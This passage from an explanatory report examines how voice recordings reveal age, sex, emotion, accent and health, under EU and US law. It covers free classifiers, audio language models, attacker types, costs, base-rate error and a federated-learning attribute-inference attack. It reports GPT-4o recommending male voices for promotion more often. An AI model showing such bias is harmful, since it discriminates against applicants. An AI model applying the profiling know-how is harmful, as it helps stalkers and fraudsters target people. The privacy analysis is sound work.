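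| A company sorts callers by sex or age | Allowed with notice; probably high-risk from December 2027 |

The Act gives little protection against a private individual who analyses a neighbour's or former partner's voice, because Article 2(10) exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes from the duties that apply to users. Other laws may still prohibit what that person does with the result.

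### Data protection and biometric law

Older privacy laws mostly focus on identifying people. Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to biometric data used for "uniquely identifying a natural person", a phrase He and colleagues quote. A system that estimates a caller's age or mood without trying to identify them may fall outside that clause. If the recording relates to an identifiable person, it is still personal data and the regulation's general rules apply.

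Rahman and colleagues note that European guidance on anonymisation names inference as a privacy risk, alongside singling a person out and linking records about the same person. An organisation that releases anonymised speech should therefore check which attributes a classifier can still recover, even if nobody can match the voices to names.

Illinois has one of the strictest American laws, the Biometric Information Privacy Act. According to He and colleagues, it requires companies to get informed written consent before collecting a voiceprint, a pattern that can identify a person by voice. People can sue for fixed damages without waiting for a regulator, and they file hundreds of cases a year, many about facial recognition. California's privacy law also covers recordings from which somebody could extract a voiceprint.

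He and colleagues argue that a model which can recognise speakers may store something equivalent to a voiceprint. Their argument is about identification and does not establish whether these laws restrict a system that only infers traits. The kind of speaker-recognition network that Rahman and colleagues used is a clearer case, because it produces a vector designed to distinguish people, even when the user wants only a label for age or accent.

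Anti-discrimination law can apply even if nobody asks a model to infer a trait. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act prohibits employers from discriminating by sex. In one study, He and colleagues gave GPT-4o recordings of 43 synthetic voices saying the same sentence, "I consider myself a great construction worker", and asked whether to promote the speaker. The model recommended 13 of the 20 male voices and 8 of the 23 female ones. The sample is small, and some variations of the test produced little or no bias. A rule that makes models refuse questions about a speaker's sex would not prevent this kind of bias, because the prompt contained no such question.

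He et al. propose applying the principle of least privilege, a computer security rule that gives each component only the information it needs. An employer who wants a summary of an interview could transcribe it first and give the language model only the text. The model then could not respond to the candidate's voice, however it was trained. This protects people when an organisation chooses to limit its own systems, but it does not stop someone who has the recording from analysing the voice.

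## Who can mount an inference attack

Refusals, voice anonymisation and law each stop only some attackers, so the risk depends on who can attempt an inference. Audio language models have arguably enlarged that group. To infer a speaker's age, accent and mood with trained classifiers, an attacker had to find labelled recordings for each attribute and train three networks, which took expertise. With an audio language model, an attacker needs only a recording and a question.

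The argument holds for unusual questions but not for common ones. Classifiers for sex, age and emotion have been free to download for years, and some run in a web browser. People can ask general models about any other attribute, but for most of these there is little evidence that the answers are right.

### Ready-made classifiers

Training a classifier from scratch still takes work, mostly because of the labels. Public corpora supply them for age and accent, but an attacker would struggle to find enough labelled voices for attributes that few people disclose, such as income. *ITTS Attribute Classifiers (accent + age)* retrained age and accent classifiers with the published Vox-Profile recipe, using LoRA and 10 to 15 passes over the training data. Programming is also less of an obstacle than it was, because language models can write much of the code. Bellver-Soler and colleagues acknowledge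 help from Claude and GPT with theirs.

Most attackers don't need to train their own classifier. The German company audEERING shares its classifiers on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models. Hugging Face lists 1.26 million downloads for the company's age-and-sex classifier and 296,000 for an emotion classifier. Automated systems may download the same files many times, so these figures don't show how many people use the classifiers. *Speech-based Age and Gender Prediction with Transformers* (Burkhardt, Wagner and colleagues, 2023) reports an average age error of 7.1 to 10.8 years, depending on the dataset, and an accuracy of at least 91.1% for sex. A 40-year-old might therefore be estimated to be 30 or 50, so the age estimates can separate students from pensioners but are too imprecise for much finer distinctions.

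The emotion classifier emotion2vec+ has been free to download since May 2024, according to the release notes of emotion2vec (2024). The base version has about 90 million parameters and nine fixed labels, including "other" and "unknown". Its published settings list 4,096 MB of memory and no graphics memory, so an ordinary laptop should be able to run it. A much smaller imitation of the large version, *emotion2vec-web-distill (student v4)*, takes up 9.7 MB and runs in a browser in real time. Its developer made it to animate a game character's face and warns that it is not a general emotion recogniser.

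Some tools require no programming. *Gender/Speech Emotion Estimator* (Reuter, 2026), a University of Vienna web page, runs an emotion classifier and a sex classifier in the browser. The user uploads one or more recordings, clicks a button and exports the results as a spreadsheet.

Businesses can buy the same kind of inference along with a transcript. The speech-to-text service described in Inworld's *Voice Profiles* labels the speaker's age, emotion, pitch, vocal style and accent when a developer turns on one setting. Each label has a confidence score, but the documentation gives no test results showing how often the labels are right.

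The licence for audEERING's *wav2vec2-large-robust-24-ft-age-gender* forbids commercial use, whereas Reuter's page has the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. The developers of *Empathic Insight Voice Small*, a set of open models for fine-grained emotion, advise against using them for surveillance or for critical decisions about individuals. Such terms may deter a company that fears a lawsuit, but they do not technically prevent a stalker from using the files.

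### What a general model requires

A hosted audio language model requires an account and may refuse some questions. Running one at home takes more hardware than running a classifier. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B has 8.9 billion parameters, including the parts that process sound. At the usual two bytes each, they take up 17.8 GB, more than many home graphics cards can hold. The 3B version takes up 9.4 GB.

Using these models well also takes some skill. In their study of Gifts, Wang and colleagues assume the attacker knows enough to narrow down the plausible answers for an attribute. The older models they discuss also have trouble with long recordings. Qwen-Audio and SALMONN accept up to a minute of sound, and Gemini 1.5 Pro gets worse as recordings get longer. An attacker would have to cut a long phone call into pieces and combine the answers, which is part of what Gifts does. The code for Gifts has been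 public since March 2026 in an archive called *The Person Behind the Sound* (2026), so others no longer have to write their own.

General models have made it easier to infer emotion and traits from speech, but have done less to make it easier to do so reliably. A novice can upload a clip, ask a question and get an answer, but will find it much harder to check whether the answer is right. The answer can depend heavily on the prompt, and a novice with no labelled recordings cannot tell which prompt to trust. Someone who trains a classifier can set aside some of their labelled clips and measure its errors on them.

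The same is true of ready-made classifiers. A user who uploads files to Reuter's page gets a spreadsheet of emotions and has no way to check them.

### What general models add

Specialised classifiers and general audio models differ most clearly in the range of questions they can take. Inworld's service sorts speakers into four age groups and nine emotions, with "unclear" as a further option for both. A customer can't ask it whether a caller sounds drunk, or whether two people on a call seem to be married. A general model will usually attempt to answer such questions, and it can also draw on the words and the background noise.

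However, the evidence is often weakest for the questions that only a general model can answer. Ready-made classifiers exist for sex, age and broad accent group but not for income or social class, and the HearSay results of Wang and colleagues give little reason to think that general models can infer those two traits. A person who asks a general model about them may form a false belief about the speaker that they would not have got from a classifier.

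General models could also do better than a classifier on recordings unlike the classifier's training data. On podcasts, however, the classifier emotion2vec+ beat some zero-shot models and lost to others. An attacker would need labelled clips to find out which system does better on a stranger's voice messages.

### Speed and cost per clip

For a large archive, a system's speed matters as well as its accuracy. Bellver-Soler and colleagues measured how long each system took to answer twenty questions about a 5.9-second clip on one RTX 6000 Ada, a professional graphics card. The last column multiplies their times by a million, assuming the card processes one clip at a time. The memory figures cover only the parameters, at two bytes each.

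| System | Parameters (billions) | Memory (GB) | Time per clip (ms) | Time for a million clips (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| emotion2vec+ large, classifier | 0.3 | 0.6 | 10.3 | 2.9 |
| WavLM, classifier | 0.3 | 0.6 | 10.6 | 2.9 |
| ASOM | 2.2 | 4.4 | 13.1 | 3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 4.7 | 9.4 | 230 | 64 |
| DeepSER, classifier | 3.3 | 6.6 | 329 | 91 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 8.9 | 17.8 | 500 | 139 |
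| Qwen2-Audio | 8.4 | 16.8 | 545 | 151 |

The two small classifiers are the fastest, but they only choose among fixed emotions, so their times are not for answering twenty different questions. ASOM answers all twenty, and it was more accurate on podcasts than the zero-shot models. It is fast because it encodes the recording once, in 10.6 ms, and then compares the result with all possible answers in 0.6 ms. Twenty new questions add 129 ms the first time, but ASOM can then reuse their vectors for every other clip. An audio language model has to run its language model again for each question.

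DeepSER is slow for a classifier because it transcribes the speech before classifying the emotion, so a trained classifier is not always faster than a general model.

A million clips of this length contain about 1,640 hours of speech. On one card, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B would process them in under six days and ASOM in 3.6 hours. With ten cards, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B would need about 14 hours, so for a large organisation the difference is a matter of cost. Such an organisation could also use both models, screening all the clips with ASOM and then examining the 10,000 most interesting ones with Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which would take another 1.4 hours.

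These times favour the general models because the team read off the probabilities of the answer options. A model that writes out its reasons would take longer. Processing many clips at once would speed up all the systems, perhaps by different amounts.

Users of hosted services don't need their own hardware, but they pay for every question. At the prices Hume reported for its own comparison, asking twenty questions about each of a million clips would cost $1,000 with Gemini Decision 1, $5,600 with Hume's model and $88,600 with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The real cost would depend on clip length.

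None of this matters for someone with fifty voice messages, because Qwen2.5-Omni-7B would answer twenty questions about each of them in 25 seconds if they were as short as the test clip.

### Four attackers compared

The table compares four kinds of attacker. Its entries are judgements based on the evidence so far, since no study has surveyed people who carry out these attacks.

| Attacker | Access to recordings | Skill | Scale | Error they can tolerate |
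|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious individual | Voice messages, their own calls, podcasts | Little | A few clips | High, since a wrong guess costs them almost nothing |
| Stalker or fraudster | The same, plus hidden microphones, deceptive calls and scraped posts | Little to moderate | One victim for a stalker, thousands for a fraudster | High for fraudsters, lower for a stalker who wants to track one person |
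| Employer or call centre | Its own recorded calls and interviews | Moderate, or bought from a supplier | Thousands to millions of clips | Low if the results affect pay or jobs, higher for overall statistics |
| State or data broker | Bought, scraped or intercepted archives | High | Millions of clips | High for choosing whom to examine further, low for acting against someone |

A curious individual gains the most technically, because they could not have trained a classifier. But they may learn little they couldn't hear for themselves, since people can judge sex and age from a voice about as well as Gifts did. Someone who knows the speaker already knows their sex and age, and is more likely to ask about mood, honesty or illness. General models are unreliable on mood and could not detect pain from the voice.

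Nautilus' *Your Voice Gives Away Valuable Personal Information* says the risks of voice data include tracking by stalkers and abusers, and profiling or surveillance by companies. A stalker usually knows the victim's age and accent already, but tracking the victim requires recognising their voice in other recordings. Specialised speaker-recognition networks do this much better than general models.

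Fraudsters have more to gain from rough attributes. In their study of Gifts, Wang and colleagues expect attackers to sell the profiles or use them for targeted phishing. A fraudster with recordings of thousands of strangers could look for voices that sound old or confused. A ready-made age classifier might be enough to find the voices that sound old, but a general model would help more with finding those that sound confused, or with adapting a message to what each person talked about.

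A call centre has plentiful recordings, which it can link to names, purchases and complaints. It can also pay staff to label some of the calls, then train a classifier or fine-tune a general model for its own callers. General models mainly make it cheaper for such companies to try new questions, rather than giving them a new ability. For example, a manager can ask whether agents sound bored without first commissioning a dataset. In the EU, the ban on emotion recognition at work would often make this analysis illegal.

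States and data brokers could afford trained classifiers long before general models existed. Their main difficulty is the size of their audio archives, so speed and the number of false alarms matter more to them than ease of use.

Attackers with many recordings and little expertise, such as fraudsters and small companies, probably gain the most from general models. Experts gain mainly flexibility, and private individuals usually have few recordings to analyse.

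### How many flags are right

How often a system's flags are right depends on how common the trait is, as well as on the system's accuracy. Suppose an organisation screens 10,000 people for a trait that 5% of them have. Its system flags 80% of the people with the trait (its sensitivity) and clears 80% of the people without it (its specificity).

Of the 500 people with the trait, the system flags 400. Of the 9,500 without it, the system flags 1,900. It flags 2,300 people in total, and only 17% of them have the trait. In general, with sensitivity s, specificity c and a share b of people with the trait, the proportion of correct flags is

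s b / (s b + (1 − c)(1 − b))

The same system gives very different results for traits that are more or less common.

| Share with the trait | People flagged out of 10,000 | Flagged people with the trait | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,000 | 80% |
| 20% | 3,200 | 1,600 | 50% |
| 5% | 2,300 | 400 | 17% |
| 1% | 2,060 | 80 | 4% |

Sex is in the first row, and systems identify it with well over 80% accuracy, so inferences about sex are usually right. Many illnesses are in the lower rows. If 5% of people have a trait, sensitivity and specificity must both reach 95% for half of the flags to be right.

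Even 80% is optimistic for health. In the cold-water experiment, the best trained probe detected pain from neutral sentences with an unweighted accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 74.1%. If both were 74.1% and 5% of speakers were in pain, 13% of the people it flagged would be in pain. The general models scored about 50%, so people they flagged would be no more likely to be in pain than people chosen at random.

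A second recording helps only if the errors on the two recordings are independent. If they were, and the organisation kept only the people the 80% system had flagged both times, it would have 700 people, 46% of whom would have the trait. But errors often recur with the same voice, as they did in the tests by Rahman and colleagues. A system that mistakes someone's naturally high voice for agitation will probably do so again.

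Whether 17% precision is good enough depends on who bears the consequences of the mistakes. A fraudster who calls people at random has to make 2,000 calls to reach 100 with the trait. Calling only flagged people reduces that to 575 calls, and each wrong flag wastes only a short call, so the system is useful to the fraudster even though most of its flags are wrong.

If an insurer or employer acts on the same flags, it harms the 1,900 people who were flagged but do not have the trait. An applicant wrongly marked as ill or unstable may lose a job offer and never learn why. A false inference can therefore do as much damage as a true one, so low accuracy does not make the technology harmless. The system also misses 100 people who have the trait, which matters if the purpose was to offer them help.

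Even a correct emotion flag shows only how a voice sounds to listeners, so Bellver-Soler and colleagues caution that ASOM's estimates "should not drive high-stakes decisions".

### Attackers without recordings

Some attackers have no access to recordings. In federated learning, a company improves a shared model without collecting its users' data. Each phone downloads the model, trains it briefly on its owner's speech and returns only the changed parameters. In *Personal Attribute Leakage in Federated Speech Models*, Al-Ali, Ghavamipour and colleagues (2025) tested whether the server's operator could infer speakers' attributes from those parameters alone.

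The simulated attacker follows the normal procedure but keeps a copy of the model before and after one person's phone has trained it on a single utterance. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker collects public recordings of speakers whose attributes are known, and trains a separate copy of the model on each recording.
2. For every block of parameters in a copy, the attacker computes the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum. For the small version of Whisper, this reduces 244 million parameters to 1,916 numbers.
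3. The attacker averages these numbers over all copies with the same attribute, for example all those trained on a native speaker.
4. The attacker computes the same numbers for the target's model and chooses the attribute with the nearest average.

With z for the target's numbers and m_c for the average of class c, the distance is

d(c) = ‖z − m_c‖ / (‖z‖ ‖m_c‖)

The table gives the percentage accuracy of three speech-recognition models. Each task has two classes, so guessing would be right about half the time. Dysarthria is a speech disorder caused by poor control of the muscles used for speaking.

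| Task | Wav2Vec2 | HuBERT | Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male or female | 64 | 63 | 46 |
| Age 18–24 or 35–44 | 100 | 97 | 94 |
| Native or non-native accent | 100 | 80 | 93 |
| Dysarthria or none | 59 | 76 | 81 |
| Calm or angry | 52 | 67 | 83 |
| Happy or sad | 50 | 54 | 75 |
| Calm or fearful | 46 | 48 | 73 |

Sex is among the hardest attributes to infer from changes to a model's parameters, although it is the easiest to infer from sound. Al-Ali and colleagues suggest that the models had already been trained on many male and female voices, so they need little adjustment for either. An unfamiliar accent causes more errors, and correcting them changes the parameters in a more distinctive way.

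They tested this explanation with ten accents. The attack on Wav2Vec2 initially identified each accent with at least 90% accuracy. After the team trained the shared model on 137 recordings of other speakers with these accents, the attack identified none of them with more than 20% accuracy, compared with about 10% for guessing. More varied training data can therefore protect users as well as improve recognition. The protection may not extend to accents still missing from the training data, since the attack reached F1 scores of 0.82 to 1.00 on five further accents with only six training recordings for each.

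The explanation fits age less well, because Wav2Vec2 learned from audiobooks read by adult native speakers and both age groups in the test were adult native speakers. The perfect score is also surprising because the best age classifier in Vox-Profile did much worse, even though it had access to the audio itself. The two groups here were further apart in age, but the test covered only 70 men, and some other difference between the recordings may have helped. The other samples are small too, with 24 speakers for emotion and 15 for dysarthria.

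The conditions also favoured the attacker. In every task except dysarthria, the speakers said the same words, so differences in wording could not obscure the attribute. Real users say different things, and their phones may train on many utterances at a time. The attacker also has to see each person's model changes separately, so the attack should become much harder if the system combines the changes from many users before the operator can inspect them.

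This attack requires control of the server, so only a company that runs such a system, or someone who breaks into it, can mount it. A similar problem can arise when a company processes speech in several stages. Sepanta and Brutti (2026), in *Sensitive Speaker Attribute Leakage in Speech–LLM Pipelines*, warn that emotion, age, sex and accent may remain recoverable from the vectors passed between the stages. Koduru and colleagues' probes recovered tone of voice from such vectors, so a service that deletes its users' recordings but stores the vectors may still hold much of what the voices revealed.
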